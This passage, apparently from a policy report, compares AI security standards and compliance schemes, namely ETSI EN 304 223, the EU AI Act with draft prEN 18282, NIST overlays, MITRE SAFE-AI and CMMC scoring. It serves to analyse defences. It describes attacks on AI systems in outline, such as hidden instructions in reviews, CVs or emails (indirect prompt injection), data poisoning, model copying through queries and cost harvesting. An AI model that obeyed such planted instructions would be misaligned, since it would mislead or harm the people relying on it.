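ETSI names a few threats in the introduction to EN 304 223, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, but the standard has no threat register. Under Principle 3, ETSI leaves developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own systems.

| Provision | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Review the threat model regularly and address AI-specific attacks in it |
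| 5.1.3-1.1 | Repeat the work when a setting or configuration option is new or changes | |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Manage the risks of functions that the system does not need | |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Apply controls to the risks found, weighing cost and risk tolerance | |
| 5.1.3-2 | Tell operators, and through them end-users, about threats that developers cannot resolve | Describe the risks, the possible impacts and what to do |
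| 5.1.3-3 | | Obtain assurance from outside parties responsible for some of the risks |
| 5.1.3-4 | | Monitor and review the infrastructure continuously, according to risk appetite |

Provision 5.1.3-1 makes threat analysis mandatory but only recommends covering attacks specific to AI, even though those attacks are the reason for having a separate AI standard. Read literally, it would let a firm comply with a threat model that covers only conventional threats such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

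Other provisions make that reading hard to defend. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires a firm to document the AI security risks when it decides whether to create a system, and 5.1.2-2 requires it to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks. The firm can hardly do either without considering which attacks are likely. An assessor could therefore reject the narrow threat model, but only by relying on Principle 2.

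ETSI's review schedule is looser than HITRUST's six-month rule. ETSI only recommends "regular" reviews, and its guide bases their frequency on risk, from continuous review for high-risk systems to once a year for low-risk ones. ETSI is stricter about changes, since even a changed setting triggers threat modelling under 5.1.3-1.1. The guide's examples include new options for user feedback and a different threshold for detecting fraud. The review vendor might go a year without a scheduled review, yet have to redo part of its threat model several times because its engineers changed settings.

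The main room for judgement is in 5.1.3-1.3, where operators choose controls according to cost and their own risk tolerance. The guide illustrates this with a chatbot whose indirect prompt injection risk is high when a firm uses it for recruitment but low when it summarises internal documents. The review vendor's risk falls somewhere in between, because it summarises documents written by strangers. Suppose the vendor finds that hidden instructions could distort its reports, prices a check on finished reports at €40,000 a year, and decides to rely on its existing input filter instead. An assessor can confirm that the vendor estimated the risk, set its tolerance beforehand and treated similar risks alike. ETSI sets no maximum tolerance, so the assessor has little basis for rejecting the decision just because the remaining risk seems high.

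Letting firms weigh cost is reasonable, because a small charity and a bank do not need the same protection. But the operator decides how much risk to accept, while its customers, or people whose data it holds, may suffer much of the damage. Provision 5.1.3-2 partly corrects this. If OpenAI can't resolve prompt injection, it has to tell the vendor, and the vendor has to tell the hotel chain's staff, who can then check surprising claims against the original reviews. The duty covers only threats that the developer cannot resolve, so a vendor that could afford a better check but chose not to buy it might argue that it has nothing to disclose.

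### Meeting every applicable "shall"

To meet ETSI EN 304 223, an organisation has to satisfy every "shall" provision that applies to it, up to 49 if it has all the relevant roles. The standard uses no maturity levels, scores or averages, so unlike under HITRUST, strong backups can't compensate for a missing input filter.

A review vendor without any filter would probably fail 5.2.1-4.1, which requires developers, data custodians and operators to apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs "when designing the model". The vendor could still argue that this doesn't apply to it, because OpenAI designed the model. An example in the guide supports the stricter reading: a chatbot builder uses another company's model and sanitises incoming prompts. But the guide isn't binding, so the assessor would have to choose between the two readings.

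An assessor can easily tell whether a firm has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities or released cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that let recipients check that nobody has altered a model's files. Other requirements are harder to judge because they depend on words such as "proportionate", which describes the protection required for confidential training data and model weights.

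The hardest provision is 5.1.2-2, on withstanding adversarial attacks. NIST reports that new attacks often defeat existing defences, so nobody can guarantee this, and ETSI concedes in 5.1.3-4 that AI systems remain at higher risk even with controls. If an assessor took "withstand" literally, hardly any system would pass. A workable reading would require the firm to test the system against known attacks and act on the results, but ETSI does not specify which attacks or how much attacker success is acceptable.

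The all-or-nothing threshold makes these readings more important. One mistaken judgement could fail a sound firm, as it could if HITRUST required full marks. An assessor who wants to avoid such a failure can interpret a doubtful provision generously, and outsiders might never see the interpretation.

Applicants can also affect how many provisions they have to meet. If the review vendor described itself only as a system operator, it would avoid 5.2.2-2 and almost all of Principle 8, so an assessor has to check the claimed roles first. ETSI also calls certain developer provisions "less applicable" to systems with open-source models, which is hard to translate into a pass or a fail. Its guide marks some example measures as not applicable to small organisations, although EN 304 223 makes no exception for size.

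### Conformance assessment and certification

ETSI plans to address these uncertainties in TS 104 216, a specification for assessing conformance to EN 304 223. The standard already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, and no published version had been found by early December. It is therefore still unclear what evidence ETSI will expect for each provision, when an assessor will have to test the running system, and what will happen if a firm skips a recommendation without a good reason. The existing guide doesn't settle these points because ETSI excluded verifying conformity from its scope, though ETSI suggests using the guide to develop a test plan.

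No certification against EN 304 223 had been found by then either, though a small or very recent scheme could exist. ETSI (2026) has published a method for continuously auditing AI systems, but in a separate specification, TS 104 008. A further report, TR 104 159, is due to apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive rules where ETSI thinks them necessary. That report might eventually make some of the open wording more specific for systems like the review vendor's.

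The standard can still spread through contracts. Under 5.1.2-7, a firm that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. The guide suggests that a chatbot builder ask its cloud and model suppliers for evidence of compliance. A small organisation that receives no evidence can read the supplier's documentation and record its findings on a wiki page.

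This evidence may be only the supplier's own declaration. A Level 1 entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry is also a self-declaration, but it follows a standard questionnaire and is public. A customer can learn more by asking which provisions the supplier considered inapplicable and how it met the open-ended ones. For provision 5.2.2-2, the answer should include the actual query limit or the measure the supplier uses instead.

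## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to make those systems secure. The article is short and general. A separate European standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft but should eventually supply the detail. If the European Commission approves the final version, systems that conform to it will be legally presumed to meet the parts of Article 15 that it covers.

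### The attacks that Article 15 names

The Act places the duty on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or biometric identification. AI in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

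Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, through the training dataset
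- model poisoning, through ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, through inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, a term the Act leaves undefined.

Prompt injection and denial of service are missing from this list. Prompt injection fits fairly well under inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and denial of service could fall under the general duty, since it alters a system's performance.

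Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the review vendor from the earlier examples, because summarising hotel reviews is not an Annex III purpose, but it may apply to the job board. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, and deciding which applicants go forward is such a purpose. Lawyers could disagree about whether pasting CVs into a chatbot with standard prompts changes the system's purpose. If it does, the job board would have to meet the Act's security requirement for a chatbot that somebody else built.

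### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the requirements. Annex ZA of prEN 18282 sets out how the standard relates to the Act. It is a crosswalk like those described earlier, but it has legal consequences.

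Providers can also show compliance without following the standard, but they have to argue from the general wording of Article 15. An authority can still act against a system that is presumed compliant because it follows the standard, but it has to show a fault in the system or a shortcoming in the standard.

Article 42(2) offers a second route through a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity certification scheme. The Commission must have published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption again applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate covers. The first EU scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. EUCC was not designed around attacks such as data poisoning, so a certificate might support only part of a provider's case.

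None of HITRUST's certificate, a STAR for AI listing or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a presumption of conformity by either route. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It found basic differences in what the two documents mean by "risk" and in the purposes of their management systems.

### Who assesses the system, and from when

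The type of system largely determines who assesses it. In the table below, a notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can write itself if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
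| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore assess itself with or without prEN 18282, and no outsider has to approve the result before the software goes on sale. The standard matters more to a biometrics firm, which can't choose self-assessment without harmonised standards or common specifications.

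The dates come from a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Without it, Annex III systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators gave late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

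Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The amendment also clarified this grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, while an identical tool launched a month later would have to meet it.

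### The draft standard

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which is about 55 pages long. It is for high-risk systems, though providers of other systems can use it too. The full draft is for sale, and the free sample ends partway through the definitions. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, but only the headings of those clauses and of the annexes are free to read.

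| Clause | Subject |
|---|---|
| 5 | How threats, vulnerabilities and measures fit together, and the required outcomes |
| 6 | The system's circumstances, including its use, assets and deployment |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities specific to AI |
| 8 | Threats |
| 9 | Which risks are relevant, and when to accept them |
| 10 | Measures against each kind of attack |
| 11 | Testing, including acceptance criteria |
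| 12 | Documentation |

The order suggests that the provider has to build a threat model, choose measures to address the threats, test them and document the work. Unlike HITRUST, CEN and CENELEC also organise the measures by attack. Clause 10 has a part for each of the five items in Article 15, and each part has headings for the Act's five verbs, so a provider has 25 combinations to consider. "Control" here means a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its meaning in most security standards.

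The definitions and headings give this picture of the five parts. The table pairs them with tests according to the headings of clause 11.

| Item | Meaning | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data the system uses or looks up while running | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating ready-made components used in training | Poisoning resistance |
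| Evasion | Altering the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting, inferring or reconstructing training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | No definition in the Act or the free sample | Model or algorithm exploitation |

The draft's definition of data poisoning is broader than NIST's, which concerns training. If a recruitment tool looks up candidates' web pages, planting a page to mislead it could count as data poisoning under the draft even if nobody tampered with the training data. If the page contained an instruction to the tool, it would also be an indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines separately.

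The draft standard may cover prompt injection in less detail than the other attacks. It most likely does so in a part of clause 10 on generative AI, which has no subheadings and is about a page long at most. CEN and CENELEC may simply reuse the measures against evasion for prompt injection, although the two attacks often need different defences.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Article 15 of the Act covers both. If an attacker used a stolen administrator's password to change the ranking of applicants, the provider would need evidence beyond prEN 18282 that it had taken suitable precautions. HITRUST divides the work in a similar way, but requires organizations seeking its AI certification to take a general assessment at the same time.

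The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk could cause trouble in the Commission's review. CEN and CENELEC repeat the Act's definition of risk, which concerns harm in general, but in a note to their definition of cybersecurity risk they describe threats that "cause harm to an organization". A hidden instruction in one candidate's CV might barely harm the software firm but deprive another candidate of a job. The draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so a sensible reader would count the candidate's loss. But the note gives a provider some basis for leaving it out, and the Commission had already objected to how ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk.

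### Objective criteria for an open-ended duty

The draft's scope sets an ambitious aim of providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. Such criteria are more important here than in a voluntary standard such as EN 304 223. If an assessor reads that standard too generously, a customer can ignore the result and ask for more evidence. But authorities in every member state must start by presuming that a provider who meets a harmonised standard complies with the law, even if the standard is too lenient. Most Annex III providers will also assess their own systems, and they have a commercial interest in passing.

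The Commission's review checklist reflects this concern. Under the checklist, standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the firm that makes it. In February 2025 the Commission applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the Act and found several problems, including with the level of detail in their technical requirements. The May 2026 version of prEN 18282 came more than a year later, so it may have fixed any such problems.

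Objectivity is difficult to combine with Article 15's requirement for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Suppose each account is limited to 60 queries a minute, and that copying a small model for scoring applicants takes 6,000 answers, while copying a larger one takes 5 million. One account could copy the small model in 100 minutes but would need 58 days for the large one, so the limit would hinder copying of the large model but barely protect the small one. A stricter limit for everyone would burden the large model's customers without much benefit.

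A standard could express the criterion in several ways. These are invented examples:

| Criterion | What an assessor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider applies a suitable query limit | Whether a limit exists | Assessors can disagree about "suitable" |
| No account can send more than 60 queries a minute | Whether the system refuses the 61st query | The number suits some models much better than others |
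| After 100,000 queries, a tester's copy agrees with the model in no more than 80% of cases | The result of an attempted theft | The result depends on the tester's method, and somebody has to choose both figures |

The last version comes closest to the security goal, because it measures how hard the model is to copy and leaves the provider free to choose its defences. To make that measurement reproducible, the standard would have to specify the attack and what the attacker knows. Under adversarial testing, the draft has headings on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These headings show that CEN and CENELEC have addressed the right questions, but not how strict the requirements are.

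The "Acceptance criteria" section fills less than a page in both the original and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). That is too short to set a separate threshold for every attack and kind of system. It could contain a general rule, perhaps that providers must set and justify their own pass marks before testing. Such a rule would stop providers from choosing a mark after seeing the result, but providers with equally dangerous systems could still choose very different marks. More specific criteria may appear among the measures in clause 10.

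CEN and CENELEC also let a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since defences change quickly and a small firm may be unable to retrain a model it bought. But a self-assessing provider would decide both what is attainable and whether its justification is good enough. The exception would be easier to defend if the alternative measure had to pass the same test as the technique it replaced.

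### The enquiry and the timetable

The standards are behind schedule. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

The cybersecurity draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026. At this stage, national standards bodies vote and interested parties can comment. The enquiry was due in August 2025, according to a catalogue record for the CEN and CENELEC draft. The record still shows the draft at the enquiry stage and lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. No result appears to have become public by early December 2026.

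A standard published on that day would not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed it and published its reference in the Official Journal. Annex III providers would have less than eleven months from that day until their obligations began, and the Commission's steps would take up part of that time.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version. If they use this shortcut for prEN 18282, they might publish it with a serious gap in its acceptance criteria even if a reader reported the gap during the enquiry. The Commission could refuse to give the standard legal effect, but that would leave providers without a harmonised standard for even longer.

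The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans at that stage to write common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review, and it could issue guidance in the meantime. Guidance might help a provider choose sensible measures, but following it wouldn't give the provider the presumption of conformity.

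### The Ombudsman's request for more transparency

The Commission gave those answers in an inquiry into how organisations write the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, had complained in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

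An expert employed by an AI provider may know a lot about what tests can measure, but may also have a reason to prefer lenient acceptance criteria. Outsiders can't examine that possibility if they don't know who proposed a criterion or who that person works for. The committee's internal platform lists only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them.

The Commission replied that draft standards have no legal effect and become part of EU law only when it publishes their references. In its view, a 2024 court ruling in favour of public access to harmonised standards therefore doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members sell standards. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers and,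 with them, much of the necessary expertise.

CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to steps beyond their usual practice, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter can't give readers the details of ongoing projects. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that these projects are confidential and refers readers to national standards bodies.

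The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is only weak evidence against the claim of industry dominance, because "independents" could include consultants whose clients are unknown, and a count of experts doesn't show who drafted the text.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. On 25 November she found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency matters for any measure with a key role in carrying out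 EU law, and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

The Commission's legal distinction between drafts and approved standards is reasonable, but it delays the strongest right of access until the wording is settled. By then, someone who thinks an acceptance criterion is too weak can only ask for a stronger one in a later version, or persuade a member state or the European Parliament to object formally. Publishing the reasons for each criterion alongside the draft would let critics test them earlier, without having to reveal what any individual expert said in a meeting.

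## United States federal controls and the defence contractor programme

CEN and CENELEC are writing a new standard for AI security alone. In the United States, NIST and MITRE have instead adapted a catalogue of controls that federal agencies already use for all their computer systems. That catalogue has no pass mark, but the Defense Department sets one in a programme that scores its contractors on a related list of requirements. Congress has ordered the department to bring AI security into that programme.

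### A general catalogue and its overlays

The catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, gives each control a short code, such as SC-05 for protection against denial of service. Many have optional enhancements, such as SC-05(03), which adds detection and monitoring. Some controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities.

An agency applies only some of the controls. It rates the harm that a failure of the system could cause as low, moderate or high, then starts from NIST's baseline set of controls for that rating. After an assessment, a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This judgement replaces a fixed pass mark, so two agencies could reach different decisions about systems with the same weaknesses.

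An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in values the controls leave blank. NIST began its AI overlays with a concept paper in August 2025. It plans to cover five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

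Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) released only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It postponed the full draft to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. The project's new name follows an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Use of the finished overlays will be voluntary.

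### How NIST rewrites a control for AI

NIST first maps the attacks in its own classification, AI 100-2, to controls in the catalogue. It then marks the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. The predictive AI outline gives two example systems, one that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed.

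The least privilege control (AC-06) is an example of how tailoring can add detail to a control. In an ordinary system, it means giving people and programs only the access they need. NIST says that in an AI system this includes the services that train, run and monitor the model. Organisations should consider giving each service its own identity and restricting it to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. In the recruitment tool, the service that scores CVs could then use the model without being able to alter its training data.

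The vulnerability scanning control (RA-05) also leaves the timing of scans blank. NIST recommends scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses according to risk.

RA-05 is the only one of the outline's 11 worked examples in which NIST fills in a blank. In the other ten, NIST changes only the discussion, which is the explanatory text that accompanies a control. It doesn't change the requirement itself in any of them. The discussion offers guidance but adds no duty, so an organisation could ignore the new text on AI and still meet the control as written. Later drafts may go further, because the format allows changes to requirements and NIST has asked for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

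The control closest to a query limit is SC-05(03), in which NIST tells organisations to protect the model against "uncontrolled queries" and to watch for activity outside known limits. The control's discussion is about keeping the system working, but the only attack NIST cites is NISTAML.031, model extraction. Monitoring queries can help against both outages and extraction, though the right settings differ. For example, an alert set at 10,000 queries a minute could catch a flood but miss someone copying the model slowly over two months.

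NIST will also have to revisit the mapping. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition of its classification of attacks, with a separate index of attacks on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

### From a threat to an assessor's question in SAFE-AI

MITRE had already tried a similar exercise in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which observed that NIST had not revised its catalogue for AI and worked out which existing controls matter most for AI systems. The framework adds to three of the seven steps that agencies follow to manage security risk: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them.

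They begin with threats, which they link to techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. They then divide the system into four elements:

- the environment, such as networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, meaning the application, AI software and operating system
- the AI model
- the data used to train and tune it.

For each of 40 threats, a table lists the relevant controls under each element and describes the risk that remains once they are in place. Of the resulting 100 controls, MITRE's table shows 78 in the moderate baseline, seven only in the high baseline and 15 in no baseline. An agency with a moderate-impact system would therefore spend most of its effort re-examining controls it should already have.

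The threat list goes beyond ATLAS to include general problems such as power failures and inadequate backups. One entry describes altered documents as a threat to Google DocumentAI, a document-reading service, and another mentions the IRS, the US tax agency. MITRE probably drew some entries from work on processing tax documents, so an agency with a very different system should check for threats that MITRE had less reason to consider.

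Cost harvesting, or running up the operator's bill with useless or unusually expensive queries, is a good threat to follow because query limits address part of it. Kressel and colleagues assign three controls to this threat, all under both the environment and the platform:

| Control | Baselines that include it | What the assessor asks about |
|---|---|---|
| SC-05, denial-of-service protection | Low, moderate and high | The controls used against cost harvesting |
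| SC-06, resource availability | None | How the agency protects resources, for example with priorities or quotas |
| AU-06(05), integrated analysis of audit records | High only | How the agency analyses records to find unusual activity |

Each question comes with a model answer for the agency to complete. The answer for SC-05 begins with a blank for the controls, followed by a statement that the agency has employed them against cost harvesting. An agency could fill in "a limit of 60 queries a minute for each account". Neither the question nor the model answer covers whether that limit is low enough, so the assessor has to ask.

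If an ordinary query costs the agency one cent and a specially written one costs 50 cents, an account sending 60 queries a minute can cost the agency $864 a day with ordinary queries and $43,200 with expensive ones. A quota on computing time would stop the expensive queries much sooner. Such a quota falls under SC-06, which the agency would not have considered if it had stopped at its baseline, so SAFE-AI adds something useful to the agency's normal process here.

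Kressel and colleagues explicitly mention query limits under a separate threat, denial of service, where they suggest limiting how many queries the system handles "at any one time". This protects the computers from overload, but without a limit on each account, one attacker could use up the whole allowance and lock out everyone else.

The table is weaker on model copying. Its entry on model exposure includes attackers who collect enough information to build an equivalent copy, but the controls listed there cover areas such as access, logging and encryption, and omit SC-05. SC-05 appears under insecure APIs, an entry that covers attackers who learn about a model through its interface. However, all the questions for SC-05 concern denial of service or cost harvesting. An assessor who followed them would not ask whether the query limit makes the model hard to copy, although MITRE links query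 limits to model extraction in ATLAS itself.

### What each starting point can miss

Reusing the SP 800-53 catalogue lets agencies use the staff, documents and assessors they already have for it. Kressel and colleagues expect the assessment process to stay largely the same. Agencies can also use familiar rules for dividing responsibility with suppliers. If an agency rents a model, for example, the provider might enforce the query limit while the agency watches for unusual use by its own staff.

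People who map AI threats to existing controls risk settling for the closest one. For evasion, SAFE-AI lists account monitoring, detection of unsanctioned information, and input validation. It assigns all three to the platform and lists none for the model. None of them requires developers to make the model harder to fool, for instance by training it on manipulated inputs. An agency could therefore satisfy all three with an image classifier that fails when a few pixels are altered.

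At least one omission comes from MITRE's selection of controls rather than a gap in the catalogue. SP 800-53 has a control on filtering outputs (SI-15), which NIST names as a candidate for the predictive AI overlay, but MITRE's 100 controls leave it out. HITRUST's requirements include output filters.

New requirements can specify the measure needed against a particular attack, but the people writing them may overlook ordinary weaknesses. HITRUST and the European committee leave those mostly to other documents. Assessors also don't have much experience testing new requirements when they are first introduced.

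It is probably better to start from the attacks, use an existing control where it counters the attack, and write a new one where none does. NIST's invitation to propose new controls allows this. SAFE-AI's column on remaining risk also helps, because it shows readers that the listed controls don't remove all the risk. For prompt injection, for example, Kressel and colleagues warn that hostile text can come from any uncontrolled data source and that nobody can inspect a model's logic as they would that of ordinary software.

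### Levels and points for defence contractors

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle two kinds of government information. Federal contract information is non-public information that a firm receives or produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive, such as some technical drawings, but not secret. The programme has three levels:

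| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards for federal contract information | The contractor |
| 2 | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, for controlled unclassified information | The contractor or an authorised outside firm |
| 3 | All of Level 2, plus selected requirements from NIST SP 800-172 | A Defense Department assessment centre |

None of the 110 requirements at Level 2 is specific to AI, but the programme's scoring rules address a weakness in HITRUST's, which give every AI requirement the same weight in the average.

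Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the federal rule as it stood in June 2026, a Level 2 contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. The counts below are based on the rule's lists.

| Points lost | Likely effect of the gap | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network or theft of controlled information | 42 |
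| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 |
| 3 or 5 | Depends on how much the contractor has done | 2 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 |
| No set value | Without a system security plan, the assessor can't complete the assessment | 1 |

The two requirements with partial credit are multi-factor authentication and encryption. A firm loses three points if only its remote and privileged users need a second proof of identity, and five if nobody does. It also loses three if it encrypts information with a product that has not passed the government's validation programme, and five if it doesn't encrypt at all. For the other requirements, a firm that misses one part loses all the points. A firm that had a security plan but met no other requirement would score −203.

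A contractor with gaps can get a conditional status for up to 180 days if it meets the conditions in section 170.21 of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*. Its score must be at least 80% of 110, which is 88. It must also have a dated repair plan for every gap, and it can defer only one-point requirements. The only exception is encryption with an unvalidated product, which loses three points.

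Six requirements can never be deferred: controlling external connections, controlling what the firm publishes, having a system security plan, escorting visitors, keeping physical access logs and managing physical access. All but the security plan are one-point requirements, so the drafters evidently didn't think the weights alone identified everything urgent. Level 3 has the same 0.8 minimum and its own list of seven requirements that can't be deferred. Level 1 allows no deferral.

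Suppose a contractor fails ten one-point requirements, uses an unvalidated encryption product and doesn't scan its systems for vulnerabilities. It loses three points for the encryption and five for the scanning, so its score is 110 − 10 − 3 − 5 = 92. That is 83.6% of the maximum, above the 80% minimum, but the firm gets no status because it can't defer a five-point requirement. If it had started scanning before the assessment, it would have scored 97 and could have received conditional status, provided that none of the ten one-point gaps was on the list of six. It would then have 180 days to close all 11 gaps and pass a second assessment of those requirements, or the status would expire.

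The type of gap therefore usually matters more than the total score. A firm with 22 deferrable one-point gaps scores 88 and gets conditional status, while a firm with a single three-point gap scores 107 and gets no status, unless the gap falls under the encryption exception. The 0.8 minimum only limits how many small gaps a firm can have. Under HITRUST's ai1 rules, by contrast, an applicant can score zero on any seven of the 44 AI requirements and still pass.

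A contractor can score 110 even if some controls are incomplete. Assessors count a control with a temporary deficiency as met if the contractor has an operational plan that shows progress on correcting the deficiency. They also accept lasting exceptions that the contractor describes in its security plan. These allowances are sensible for a machine that can't run modern software, but they give assessors considerable discretion.

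The weights also depend on which threats were considered when they were set. For example, a contractor might connect a language model to controlled drawings in a way that lets a hidden instruction in an email make the model send them to an outsider. The closest Level 2 requirement is probably AC.L2-3.1.3, which covers the flow of controlled information and is worth one point. If the assessor recorded the weakness only under that requirement, the contractor would score 109 and could leave it unfixed for 180 days, even though it could lead to the kind of theft that the five-point category describes.

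### What the Defense Department requires now

Under the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the department had planned to introduce the programme in four phases over three years. Phase II would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from 10 November 2026. In July 2026 the department suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, which is still under way (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

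Phase I remains in force. The department can still require Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026), and contractors must still protect controlled information. During the pause, the department also relies on its own evaluations against SP 800-171 Revision 2. The suspension therefore affects who checks a contractor's score more than how it is calculated.

A false self-assessment score can be expensive. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that accepted cybersecurity terms in their contracts without doing the work to comply.

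Cost was the main reason for the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Critics said the programme burdened smaller businesses most. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted it to rely less on point-in-time assessments. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). No replacement for the suspended phase appears to have taken effect by early December.

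### Section 1513 and AI security

Congress had already ordered an addition to the programme when contractors were asking for it to be made lighter. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then add the framework to its procurement rules and CMMC, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

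OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a page from a company that sells compliance services, lists source code, model weights, training data and algorithms among the technology covered. This is a large change from CMMC, which protects information that the government shares with a contractor, because a model's weights may be the contractor's own product. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, a summary in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits and should work with industry and universities.

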